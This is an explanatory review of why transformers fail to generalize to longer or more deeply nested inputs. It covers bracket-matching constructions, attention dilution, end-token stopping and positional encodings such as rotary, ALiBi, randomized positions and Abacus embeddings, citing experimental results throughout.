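Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, collect algorithms that a person can write directly into a transformer's weights. One of them checks nested brackets without a stack. Every bracket carries a mark, which is 1 while the bracket is unmatched and 0 afterwards. In each round, every bracket looks up the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. If the nearest one to the right of an opener is a closer of the same type, both marks change to 0. The string `([{}]())` takes three rounds:

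| Round | Unmatched brackets at the start | Pairs matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `([{}]())` | `{}` and `()` |
| 2 | `([])` | `[]` |
| 3 | `()` | `()` |

The model can use attention to find the nearest unmatched bracket on the left. It scores each earlier position by dividing its place in the string by the string's length, then subtracts 1 if the bracket there already has a match. Every unmatched bracket therefore scores higher than every matched one, and the nearest unmatched one scores highest. A feed-forward network compares the bracket types and updates the marks that show which brackets are matched. The construction assumes that attention selects only the top-scoring position instead of averaging over positions.

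Each round clears one level of nesting and takes at least one layer, so a 12-layer model can clear at most 12 levels this way. At depth 13, the outermost pair is still unmatched when the layers run out. Length alone doesn't add rounds, since a thousand pairs side by side need only one. The model would get the inner brackets right and the outermost wrong, like a full stack that drops its oldest item.

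Running out of layers shows a limit on reuse rather than a loss of memory, since all the brackets and their marks are still there to read. Each layer has its own weights, so training has to produce the same matching rule separately for each round. A model that learned the rule in three layers has three copies of it and can't run a fourth round.

A causal language model couldn't use this method unmodified, because an opener can't attend to the closer that comes after it. The repeated retrieval described earlier is an alternative that needs no extra layer for each level, because it retrieves the right opener directly. If the models trained on nested plans used one layer for each level, those with more layers should have reached greater depths. They didn't reliably do so, so a shortage of layers is a weak explanation for their failures.

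### What a fixed number of layers can express

A transformer can express a task if some setting of its weights performs it, even if training would never find that setting. For a single bracket type, Yang and colleagues' construction uses only two layers. The first layer computes the running average described earlier, in which openers count as 1 and closers as −1. A negative average means a closer came too early, and the second layer averages these errors. The string is balanced if the final running average is 0 and there were no errors.

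This works at any depth and length, as long as something can distinguish an exact 0 from a very small number. In a string of n tokens, the average error can be as small as 1/n². At 1,000 tokens, a network that has to answer yes or no must separate 0 from 0.000001, and any fixed threshold will fail at some greater length.

With several bracket types and a maximum depth of D, the matching procedure needs D rounds. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer has to grow in proportion to the length of the string to recognize even bounded nesting, although a recurrent network of constant size can do it.

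In the proof, two people each hold some of the tokens and work out the model's answer together. Attention divides one sum by another, so each person can add up their own share and send only the totals. The length of the message depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the length of the string. But for some ways of dividing up the tokens, checking the brackets correctly requires a longer message than this, so a small one-layer model can't do it. The argument doesn't extend to a second layer, whose inputs already mix both people's tokens.

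Yang and colleagues also point to constructions for unlimited depth, so a fixed number of layers doesn't rule out unlimited nesting in principle. But their rules for these constructions allow numerical precision to increase with input length, which a real computer can't provide indefinitely.

### Short programs and longer inputs

Zhou and colleagues tried to predict when a transformer will learn a general solution to a task that it can express. They used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Each line of a RASP program needs at most one layer, and RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They restricted the language to small whole numbers and simple operations on positions. For example, a program can move one place along a sequence, but it can't find the middle by halving the length.

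Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can perform the task at every length, a short program in the restricted language solves the task, and the training data rule out any shorter program that would fail on other inputs. They offer this as a way to predict behavior and don't claim that trained models run the program.

In their copying experiments, models trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols could copy 50 symbols perfectly if no symbol occurred twice. When the sequences used only two symbols, the models failed at greater lengths. The whole sequence stays in context in both tasks, so the difference must come from how the models retrieve symbols. Without repeats, a model can retrieve by content, looking up its last written symbol in the original sequence and copying whatever followed it. With only two symbols, that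 cue matches many places, so the model has to retrieve by position, which did not generalize to longer sequences.

Supplying addresses for digits helped models add numbers longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues put matching labels beside the digits of two numbers and had the model write their sum starting from the last digit. Most of the models trained this way on numbers with more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, whereas models without such help did no better than chance on numbers five digits longer than those in training.

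Cheng (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, disputes the conjecture. Cheng generated 1,382 tasks on strings of 0s and 1s, each defined by the shortest program that performs it, and trained six-layer transformers on 137 of them. The models were almost perfect at the training lengths and scored close to zero on longer inputs. (The thesis gives the training lengths as 21 to 30 in one place and treats 21 to 30 as a failed test range in another.)

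That result does not refute the conjecture by Zhou and colleagues, which requires a short program for predicting the next token. Cheng's programs turn a whole input into a whole output of the same length, and the two kinds of program can differ greatly in difficulty. Cheng's simplest program returns its input, so the model has to copy a string of 0s and 1s, a two-symbol copying task that the original conjecture already classed as hard. The thesis does show that a short description of a task does not guarantee generalization, because writing the output one token at a time can add a retrieval problem that the description leaves out.

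Later work has replaced part of the conjecture with a theorem. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, describe C-RASP, a version of the language based on counting. If a C-RASP program with access to positions can perform a task, transformers provably generalize to longer inputs under an idealized model of training. No such program can perform one of the simplest memory tasks, in which each a or b in a string overwrites a stored value, each e leaves it unchanged, and the program must determine whether the final value is b.

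Sarrof and colleagues give an example about coloured balls in a bag. If nobody may add a colour that is already there or remove one that isn't, a model needs only a counter, because it can tell whether the bag contains red by counting the times red was added and removed. If these redundant actions are allowed, the counts are not enough, and the model needs a memory that returns the most recent action involving red.

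If transformers were generally unable to return the latest entry, that would be serious evidence against a reusable store. The experiments that Sarrof and colleagues cite agree with the theory's prediction of this failure, but the theory concerns lengths that grow without limit. A read that eventually fails may still work well far beyond the training range. Some of the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained could still find a symbol's most recent occurrence in sequences far longer than those in training.

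### Training examples beyond a model's reach

Too few layers can also change what a model learns. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the model must decide, for every pair of points in a network, whether a path of links connects them. This resembles following a chain of pointers.

The number of links the model can follow triples with each layer. Suppose every point has a list of the points within r links of it. Attention can match two points whose lists overlap, and these may be up to 2r links apart. Copying the second point's list into the first's then extends the first list to points up to 3r links away. The lists begin with immediate neighbours, so r is 1 at the start, 3 after one layer, 9 after two and 3^L after L layers.

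Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can have weights that make it correct on every graph whose diameter is at most 3^L. The diameter is the largest number of links on a shortest path between two connected points. They also prove that no setting with non-negative weights is correct on every graph of diameter 3^L+1, if the graphs have enough points. Trained models with two and three layers matched the theory. They were over 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 and 27 links apart, respectively, and unreliable beyond that. An ordinary two-layer transformer had the same limit of 9 links.

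Ye and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points to tell whether two points were connected. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten points. Two layers were enough for these chains, since their ends are only nine links apart. According to Ye and colleagues, the models had learned a heuristic of calling two points connected if both had many links. This usually works on random graphs, but it fails when a graph has two separate clusters and every point has many links within its own cluster.

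The training data caused this failure. Some of the random graphs had diameters above 9, and on those the general method finds no path and gives the wrong answer. The heuristic often gets those cases right, so training strengthened it. When Ye and colleagues removed these graphs, the same kind of two-layer transformer learned a solution that worked on the separate chains.

Training on examples that were too easy also hurt generalization. A one-layer model can handle graphs with diameters of up to 3, and it generalized best when the training graphs had a maximum diameter of 3. With a limit of 2, it didn't generalize to longer chains, and with a limit of 4, it struggled to learn the general method.

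Layer count can't explain a model's failure on the ten-point chains, so it is correct to conclude that a model that fails on them uses a heuristic. But two-layer transformers aren't limited to heuristics, since they learned the general method from other training data. The tripling also makes layer count an unlikely explanation for some failures of large models. Two layers could in principle cover a chain of eight links, but the pretrained models described earlier, which have many more layers, mostly failed on chains of eight functions. This comparison is rough because those chains also required the model to add a number at every step.

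### Reusing one layer

A model that applies the same layer repeatedly doesn't need to learn a separate copy of the rule for each level of nesting. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built such a model to evaluate expressions with nested brackets. On each pass, it counts brackets to find the most deeply nested parts, evaluates them and leaves everything else unchanged. With `((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0))`, the first pass turns both inner expressions into 1, and the second evaluates `(1 AND 1)`. The model stops when no brackets remain.

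Ito and colleagues trained it on expressions of depth 1 and 2. It then made no errors on true-or-false logic, arithmetic or list operations at any depth from 3 to 30, with 100 test problems at each depth. The version for true-or-false logic has only 280 parameters. At least nine out of ten training runs succeeded on each task.

Ordinary looped transformers, which also reuse their weights, did much worse when trained on the same data. Ito and colleagues gave the models the depth of each test problem so that they would make the right number of passes. At depth 3, the models scored 50% to 61% on true-or-false logic, where guessing gives 50%. They scored 10% to 23% on arithmetic, where guessing gives 10%, though few of the arithmetic runs had learned the training depths well enough to be included.

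The comparison tests whether models fail because they have too few layers. The ordinary looped models had as many passes as they needed and still failed, so they hadn't learned a step that works at every level. The successful model shows that one reusable step, learned at depths 1 and 2, can be enough for depth 30. But unlike the ordinary models, it had bracket counting built in, and its designers made each pass ignore everything outside the innermost brackets. Its success is therefore no evidence that an ordinary transformer would learn such a step unaided.

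### Attention spread over more tokens

Even a model with enough layers has to find the right item at each step, and softmax makes this harder as the input grows. Suppose that the right token has a score of s+g and that each of the other n−1 tokens has a score of s. The weight on the right token is

$$w=\frac{e^{s+g}}{e^{s+g}+(n-1)e^{s}}=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n-1}$$

If the right token's advantage g stays fixed, its attention weight falls as tokens are added, because each one makes the softmax denominator larger. With g=5, e^g is about 148, and the weight falls from 0.75 among 50 tokens to 0.23 among 500.

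| Tokens | Weight with g=5 | Advantage needed for a weight of 0.75 | Weight if g grows with log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 5.0 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.23 | 7.3 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 9.6 | 0.91 |

A low attention weight on the right token doesn't always produce a wrong answer. Suppose the right token stands for `[`, while 80% of the other tokens stand for `(` and the rest for `[`. With 50 tokens, the attention-weighted average is 80% `[`. With 500, it is only 38% `[`, so a later layer that goes by the majority would choose the wrong bracket. The majority changes to `(` at 249 tokens, even though the stored bracket is unchanged and still gets the highest attention score.

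Training on short strings does little to increase a model's advantage in attention scores beyond what those strings require. Yang and colleagues include a proof that a transformer's internal values stay within fixed bounds at any input length if its positional encodings do. The attention scores are then bounded too, which limits how large the advantage can be. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that softmax with bounded scores spreads its weight almost evenly once the input is long enough.

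Exact retrieval at any chosen length is still possible. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues construct a one-layer transformer that returns the item at a given position. They give each position a vector nearly at right angles to all the others, then multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the maximum length. This keeps at least three quarters of the attention on the right item. The score advantage the right item needs grows by only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, but it doesn't grow automatically in a model with fixed parameters.

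Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured this kind of spread in a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model reads a collection of documents and a question, then writes the ID number of the document that answers the question. They trained it on collections of 256 documents. On one set of web-search questions, it chose the right document 95.8% of the time with about 45,000 tokens, but 0.2% with about a million.

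In one of the later layers, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. The overall size of the output hardly changed because other documents made up the difference. Individual attention heads also became less reliable, but they still gave the right document the top score more often than the model named it. Errors where a head scored the right document highest are access failures, since the document was present but contributed too little to the average.

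The most direct remedy is to multiply the scores by the logarithm of the input length, as in the last column of the table above. Gollapudi and colleagues combined such scaling with a step that limits attention to a few documents, and accuracy at a million tokens rose from 0.2% to 20.0%. A conventional search model of the same size fell from 95.5% on the small collection to 20.2%, so most of the remaining decline probably comes from the larger number of similar documents rather than the spread of attention.

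Other remedies change how attention scores become weights. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them need not dilute the rest. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a second stage that sharpens the weights after the first has normalized them. According to the paper, cutting off low scores during training is risky because a token with zero weight receives no training signal that could raise its weight again.

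*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) instead rescales the attention block's output and reports better results on several algorithmic tasks. Rescaling can restore a weakened signal, but it would probably help the document model less, because that model's output had kept its size but filled up with the wrong content.

Attention spread can explain why a model fails on longer inputs even though it stores symbols, but the model's memory still has limited reach if it finds a bracket 20 tokens back and misses it at 60. Sharpening the attention scores without retraining anything else can test this explanation. If the model then answers correctly, it already had the item and a rule for finding it. If it still fails, the correct item may also have lost its scoring advantage over other tokens, perhaps because the longer input contains positions the model has never seen.

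### Knowing when to stop

A model that writes its answer one token at a time also has to end it, which most models do by writing a special end token. If a test gives credit only when the whole answer is correct, a model that gets every symbol right but then writes an extra one gets no credit for that answer.

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the failure on longer outputs came from deciding when to stop, in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*. Their models were small and are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful. One of their tasks translates commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. They trained transformers on outputs up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones, first normally and then with the end token blocked and the correct length supplied. They also trained some models without an end token.

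| Longest training output | Model decides when to stop | Correct length supplied | Correct length supplied, trained without an end token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| 28 actions | 0% | 57% | 85% |
| 36 actions | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, stopping accounts for the entire failure. The models could produce every action in the longer outputs, so the score of 0% doesn't measure their memory. In the top row, almost half the answers are still wrong when the models are given the length. About 80% of the test commands in that row follow a pattern that never occurs in training, such as "walk around left thrice", so many of the remaining errors may have little to do with length.

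Training with an end token can also worsen a model's predictions before it has to stop. Newman and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings with two bracket types and tested them on strings about ten times longer. They scored only the choice of closing bracket, so stopping at the wrong point couldn't lower the score. With a maximum depth of 6, the models trained with an end token scored 68%, compared with 98% for those trained without one.

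In the models with an end token, the internal state for a given set of open brackets drifted steadily as the string went on, apparently because predicting the end rewards keeping track of length. On longer strings, the states moved outside the range the models had learned to handle, which may explain why they failed. This failure is evidence against a reusable store, because the way the network recorded its brackets depended on how far into the string it was. The same architecture, trained on the same strings with a different objective, would have performed better.

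In 2025, Cheng repeated the length test on a task where the model must find the most common symbol in a string and write it once for every symbol in the input. On strings of 41 to 50 symbols, accuracy was zero, but it rose to 93% when Cheng supplied the correct length. On strings of 91 to 100 symbols, it rose from zero to 90%. When the models only had to answer with a single symbol, they scored 98% and 92% without being given the length.

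The models could therefore identify the right symbol but not write it the right number of times. Writing a symbol exactly 45 times requires some way of keeping count or of comparing the output with the input, so failing to stop on a task like this is evidence that the model has no counter that works at the new length. Stopping at the wrong point is weaker evidence of a memory failure when the correct stopping point doesn't depend on anything the model has to remember.

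Problems with stopping explained only a minority of the failures in Cheng's thesis. Cheng estimated that the models produced the right content but failed to end it in about 13% of cases. For most of the 137 tasks, accuracy stayed near zero even when Cheng supplied the correct length. Cheng also inserted unique words into the sequences as landmarks, in case the models were losing their place among the repeated 0s and 1s, but this made no difference.

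## Positional encodings: why unseen positions break retrieval and what the fixes do

Attention may miss an opening bracket in a long string because many other tokens compete with it, or because the bracket is at a position or distance that never occurred in training, or both. How a transformer trained on 64 positions behaves at position 65 depends on its positional encoding.

### Five encodings

The encodings differ in how they change the attention score between a token at position i and an earlier token at position j that it attends to. In the formulas below, x is a token's vector, q and k are the query and key computed from the tokens alone, and W combines the weights that produce them. The formulas omit the division by the square root of the key's dimension.

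| Encoding | Attention score | What is new at position 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | $(x_i+p_i)^T W (x_j+p_j)$, with a learned vector p for each position | An untrained vector |
| Sinusoidal | The same, with $p_t=(\sin\theta_1 t,\ \cos\theta_1 t,\ \sin\theta_2 t,\ \dots)$ | An unfamiliar combination of wave values |
| Rotary | $q_i^T R_{j-i}\, k_j$, where R rotates pairs of numbers by an angle proportional to j−i | One new distance |
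| ALiBi | $q_i^T k_j - r(i-j)$, with a fixed positive r | One larger penalty |
| NoPE | $q_i^T k_j$ | Nothing in the formula, only one more token |

A learned absolute encoding is a table with one vector per position. Training adjusts only the entries it uses, so the vector for an unseen position, such as position 65, keeps its random initial values. If the training procedure also shrinks unused weights, the vector shrinks towards zero. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) points out that the vector contains no information about the task in either case.

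The original transformer's sinusoidal encoding computes each position's vector from sine and cosine waves, so it can produce one for any position. But the rest of the model was not trained on the vectors for unseen positions.

Rotary encoding, now the standard choice in language models, rotates the query and the key. Turning both by the same extra angle doesn't change the angle between them, so only the distance between the two tokens matters. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, give the usual speeds of rotation, where d is the number of entries in the vector and m numbers the pairs:

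$$\theta_m=10{,}000^{-2(m-1)/d}$$

With 64 entries, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000.

ALiBi lowers the attention score by a fixed amount for each token of distance. NoPE leaves out the positional encoding, but the causal mask still gives the model some information about order. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the start token a weight of 1 at position 1, 1/2 at position 2 and 1/64 at position 64, and later layers could use this weight to estimate position roughly.

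### Looking one token back

Suppose an attention head has to fetch the previous token. It trains on strings of up to 64 tokens and then has to fetch token 199 from position 200.

With a learned absolute encoding, positions 199 and 200 both have untrained vectors. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) proves that, in that case, training cannot teach the head to favour the right untrained position over the others. There are 135 untrained positions before position 200, so if their vectors are random, attention has at most a 1/135 chance (about 0.7%) of peaking on the right one.

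With rotary encoding, positions 199 and 200 differ by the same angle as positions 63 and 64, so the positional part of the score is the same as in training. Errors can occur at the 136 new distances, from 64 to 199 tokens. If the head used a single pair that turned once every 100 tokens, a token 101 places back would score as high as the previous token, and this problem could not appear in training strings of 64 tokens. Using several pairs with different speeds makes such coincidences rare.

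The spread of attention described earlier also lowers the right token's weight. If each other token's term in the softmax is 1% as large as the right token's, the right token's weight is 1/(1+63×0.01)=0.61 at 64 tokens and 0.33 at 200.

ALiBi's penalty is lowest for the current token, so a head that attends to the previous token has to use content to lower the current token's score. Once it does, longer strings have little effect on it. With r=1 and otherwise equal scores, the previous token gets about 63% of the attention on earlier tokens at either length, because the weights of distant tokens shrink so fast. The same penalty makes distant tokens hard to attend to. An opening bracket 100 tokens back would need a content score 99 points higher than the previous token's to get the same attention. A smaller r makes distant tokens easier to attend to but separates neighbours less sharply.

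A NoPE head that relied on the start token's weight to tell adjacent positions apart would have to detect smaller differences at later positions. The weights at positions 63 and 64 differ by about 0.00025, while those at positions 199 and 200 differ by about 0.000025.

Singh and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test. They trained single attention heads on strings of 8 to 16 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 20, and tested them on strings of up to 48. With the learned absolute encoding, accuracy on longer strings was about 7%, where chance is 5%. With rotary encoding, it declined gradually to 83% at 48 tokens. The rotary head's attention still peaked on the right token in every run at every length, so accuracy fell because attention spread to other tokens. ALiBi reached about 97% when the task was to look one token back but only 11% to 13% when it was to look two back, because its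 penalty can't favor a token over both nearer and farther ones.

Singh and colleagues also trained a larger model, with two layers and four heads, to copy a whole string with a shift of three places. At 48 tokens, the rotary version was still perfect. The learned absolute version scored 37%, close to the one third of positions it had trained on. It had learned to fetch the item from three places back separately at each trained position and, like Marcus's copying network, failed to reuse the operation at new ones.

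Unfamiliar distances between tokens can also cause failures, even when every position is familiar. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept the context at 256 tokens and varied only the delay before the model had to copy a group of ten tokens. All three encodings they tried did well at the training delays of 15 to 25 tokens. At other delays, rotary encoding did worst and NoPE did best. A rotary head can apply a fixed distance at new positions, but this doesn't help if the task requires a distance the model wasn't trained on.

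### Addressing by position and by content

The previous-token head finds tokens by position, whereas a head that follows w=j to the line that starts with j finds them by content. A stored item that is easy to retrieve by one method can be impossible to retrieve by the other.

Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, showed this with parity, the odd-or-even task described earlier. They used pretrained models of 350 to 560 million parameters, small by current standards. The models wrote the running answer after each bit, so each step needed only the next bit and the previous answer. They were trained on strings of 10 to 20 bits and failed on longer ones. On 40-bit strings, attention tracked the correct bit up to the twentieth and then became scrambled.

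Two changes fixed this. When the experimenters placed each bit right next to the running answer, so the model didn't have to search for it, a model with ALiBi was perfect up to 60 bits. It was also perfect when they left the bits in place but put a random word before each bit and the same word before the matching answer. After writing a word, the model could find the same word in the input and read the bit beside it.

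Ebrahimi and colleagues tried other labels to find out why the words helped:

| Labels | Result on longer strings | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random words that match | Perfect | Each word leads to one bit |
| Numbers in order | Failure | 21 and above never occurred in training |
| The same symbol everywhere | Failure | Nothing to tell the bits apart |
| Random words that don't match | Failure | No link between bit and answer |
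| Ten colour names in a cycle | Failure | Each colour leads to several bits |

The models had the bits and could combine them correctly, so they originally failed because they couldn't access the bits. But the labels didn't help the same model when it was trained from scratch. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that reading the token beside a label is a skill that carries over to longer strings only after training on ordinary language. This might explain why Cheng's landmarks didn't help, though matching labels do help models that learn addition from scratch.

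Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, compared the two kinds of addressing on a pair of tasks with the same structure. In the number task, the last token gives the number of places to step back. If that step lands on another number, the model steps back by that number, and so on until it reaches a letter. In `a b 2 1`, the final 1 leads to the 2, and the 2 leads to `a`. In the letter task, the second letter of the last pair gives the first letter of the pair to visit next. In `A1 B2 GA DG`, the G in the last pair leads to `GA`, whose A leads to `A1`.

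Urrutia and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with rotary encoding and one head per layer on each task, with chains of one to four steps. To classify the heads, they rearranged the tokens and called a head positional if its attention stayed on the same positions, or symbolic if its attention moved with the tokens. The letter task produced only symbolic heads. The number task produced positional heads that performed the steps and symbolic heads that carried the result to the last layer.

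They then lengthened the input with extra tokens placed before the answer. The model didn't need these tokens, and the chain it had to follow didn't change. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% at lengths up to 850, 53 times the training length. The model could barely do the number task beyond the training length.

To explain the difference, Urrutia and colleagues define a head's discrepancy as the largest gap between its highest attention score and the runner-up on inputs of a given length. At zero the head can't tell the right token from another. They calculated upper limits on the discrepancy for two heads that they built by hand, each with a single rotating pair. For n tokens, a rotation of θ per token and eight letters, the limits are:

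$$\Delta_{\text{number}}(n)\le\min\left\{1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}\qquad \Delta_{\text{letter}}(n)\le 1-\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{8}-n\theta\right)$$

Each pair of numbers in a query or key is a direction on a circle. The positional head has to fit n positions around that circle, so neighbouring directions end up roughly 2π/n apart, and a gap of 1−cos(2π/n) is about 2π²/n². The symbolic head has to separate only eight letters, however long the input is. Rotation still pulls its directions out of line by nθ, but it can use a very slow rotation. These are the limits for the average speeds that Urrutia and colleagues measured in one layer of their trained models:

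| Length | Number task (θ=0.8) | Letter task (θ=0.0027) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.077 | 0.263 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.130 |

With no rotation at all, as in NoPE, the limit for letters would be 0.29 at every length.

The theory correctly predicts which task extends further, but not how far. At this speed the limit for letters reaches zero at about 291 tokens, but the trained model was above 90% at 850 tokens. The trained model has many rotating pairs and twelve layers, so a limit on one hand-built head doesn't apply to it.

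Large models show the same pattern. Urrutia and colleagues gave one-step versions of the tasks to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off. At length 100, every model scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. The models are much better at following a pointer that names its target than one that counts places, so testing only the number task could have suggested that they can't follow pointers. All of these tests increased length but not the number of steps, so they don't measure depth generalization.

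### Randomized positions

Randomized positional encoding, which Anian Ruoss and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on the positions of longer strings without using longer strings. A training string of 64 tokens might receive 64 different whole numbers, drawn at random from 1 to 200 and sorted. Over many strings, training covers every number up to 200. The gap between neighbouring tokens' numbers varies and averages about three, so a head that looks one token back has to learn to pick the nearest earlier position instead of relying on a difference of exactly one.

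The method requires training with random positions, and someone has to choose the highest number in advance. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, remove the second restriction. They draw fractions between 0 and 1 in place of whole numbers, sort them and multiply them by 1,000. During testing they spread the tokens evenly over the same range:

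$$p_i=1000\times\frac{2i-1}{2\max(n_{\text{train}},\,n_{\text{test}})}$$

In a model trained on 64-token strings, the last token of a 200-token string gets position 997.5, within the trained range. Neighbouring tokens are 5 units apart, compared with an average of about 15 in training. In longer strings the tokens are closer together, but their positions never exceed 1,000.

Shimizu and colleagues trained models from scratch and tested them on six tasks. On copying, their method with sinusoidal encoding stayed roughly 80% accurate at twice the training length, while NoPE fell to around 20% at 1.5 times the training length. Ordinary consecutive positions gave almost no correct copies beyond the training length. Random whole numbers did worse than fractions, apparently because the models needed more training to learn from them.

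The gain depends on using similar positions in training and testing. With rotary encoding, average accuracy on longer copying problems was 83.7%, but it fell to zero when training positions were bunched around the middle of the range and test positions were evenly spaced. Bunching the test positions in the same way raised accuracy to 81.9%, so the drop to zero reflects the mismatch in positions rather than an inability to copy.

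The effect on ordinary language was small. In models of about 100 million parameters, Shimizu and colleagues found that average accuracy on the longer questions of seven reasoning tests rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. They also report that performance still declines as inputs get longer, as one would expect from the spread of attention.

### Rescaled rotary encodings

Position interpolation, which Shouyuan Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, scales down the positions in a long input to fit the range used in training. If that range is 64 positions and the input has 200 tokens, the method multiplies each position by 0.32, so token 200 gets position 64. The distances between tokens then also fall within the trained range.

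This causes a new problem for heads that depend on exact distances. The previous token is now 0.32 units away instead of 1, and the token closest to 1 unit away is three places back. A head that learned to attend one token back would therefore tend to attend three back. Chen and colleagues fix this with a short period of further training on longer inputs, which takes much less compute than training a new model. Other versions rescale the slow and fast rotations by different amounts.

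Without the further training, position interpolation did worse at copying than random fractions in Shimizu and colleagues' comparison. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) note in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that rescaling lets rotary models accept longer contexts but doesn't necessarily improve length generalization on tasks that require an algorithm. For a learned absolute encoding, Singh and colleagues tried stretching the table of position vectors, rescaling the positions, and reusing the last vector for all later positions, but accuracy stayed at chance each time.

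### Positions matched to the task

Some encodings give tokens the same position if they play the same role. In position coupling and Abacus embeddings, both from 2024, the position of a digit depends on its place within the number. For 42+39=81, the units digits 2, 9 and 1 could all get position 1, and the tens digits 4, 3 and 8 position 2. To add the units, the model then only has to find the tokens with a matching position, which in effect replaces addressing by position with addressing by content.

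The model has to train with these positions from the start, and a person has to know which tokens belong together. Altabaa and colleagues cite successes with such encodings on addition, a task where none of their nine general encodings worked on longer inputs.

Critics object that the encoding solves part of the task for the model. *Position as Probability* (2025), which proposes a rival method, describes Abacus embeddings as a hard-coded count that restarts at certain tokens. Attention can match two tokens because they have the same number, so the model doesn't learn any notion of distance. For brackets, the equivalent would be to use depth as the position, so that `([{}])` gets 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. Each closer would then share a number with its opener, and the model would only have to find the most recent opener with that number. This would be a useful test of whether a model can retrieve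 the right item once it has an address, but not of whether it can keep track of depth.

### Addition and random seeds

Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined several of these methods for adding long numbers. They kept the reversed digits and matching labels of the earlier addition experiments and added randomized positions and an encoding called FIRE. FIRE adds a learned function of distance to the attention score. It divides the logarithm of the distance by the logarithm of the query's position, so that the input to the function stays within a fixed range at long lengths:

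$$b(i,j)=f\left(\frac{\log(c(i-j)+1)}{\log(c\max(L,i)+1)}\right)$$

Here f is a small network, and training also sets the numbers c and L.

The models had 25 million parameters and were trained on numbers of up to 40 digits. Ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten were perfect within the training range, with almost no training error, but their accuracy at 100 digits varied widely, and the best run was more than 98% accurate. Results also varied widely across 15 models that combined three sets of starting weights with five orders of the data. Accuracy on long numbers went up and down during a single run.

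The models that failed at 100 digits had the same architecture, encoding and data as the one that succeeded, and their training scores did not predict the failures. As in the bracket search described earlier, a single failed run is therefore little evidence about the encoding.

When models trained on 10-digit numbers tried to add 11-digit ones, they often added digits next to the right ones, which suggests a retrieval failure. They made no more errors on sums that required carrying than on sums that didn't, so arithmetic was not the main difficulty. Without the matching labels, none of the encodings extended beyond the training lengths. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the wrong sums at 100 digits had just one wrong digit, so the models in the other runs had a procedure that nearly always worked.

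Zhou, Alon and colleagues also found that combining fixes doesn't always help. Randomized positions helped FIRE considerably but hurt KerpleLog, which, like FIRE, adds a function of distance to the attention score.

### Which tasks can extend

Researchers proposed several theories in 2026 to predict which positional encodings will work on longer inputs for which tasks. Han and colleagues consider a single attention head that uses only positions. They fit its scores to a task at one length, without training a transformer, and then calculate the share of new positions at which the same scores still pick the right token.

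| Task | Distance to the right token | Rotary encoding | Learned absolute encoding, last vector reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the previous token | Always 1 | Extends | Fails |
| Fetch the first token | Grows along the string | Fails | Extends |
| Copy or reverse a string | Grows or varies | Fails | Fails |

With rotary and other distance-based encodings, if a head's positional score is highest at a single distance, the head always picks the token at that distance once the string is long enough to include one. A task can therefore extend to longer strings only if nearly all the new positions need a token at the same distance.

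Fitting may also fail to find a solution that exists. A sinusoidal head can in principle fetch the previous token at any length, but a head fitted at length 20 didn't learn the right weights. It gave the right answer at 45% of new positions at length 60 and 34% at length 128.

Han and colleagues compared their predictions with small trained transformers on 35 combinations of five encodings and seven tasks. Six combinations extended to longer inputs. The predicted share was 100% for all six and at most 36% for the other 29. They acknowledge that the existing rule of thumb, that relative encodings suit fixed distances and absolute encodings suit fixed places, predicts the outcomes just as well, but their theory also explains them.

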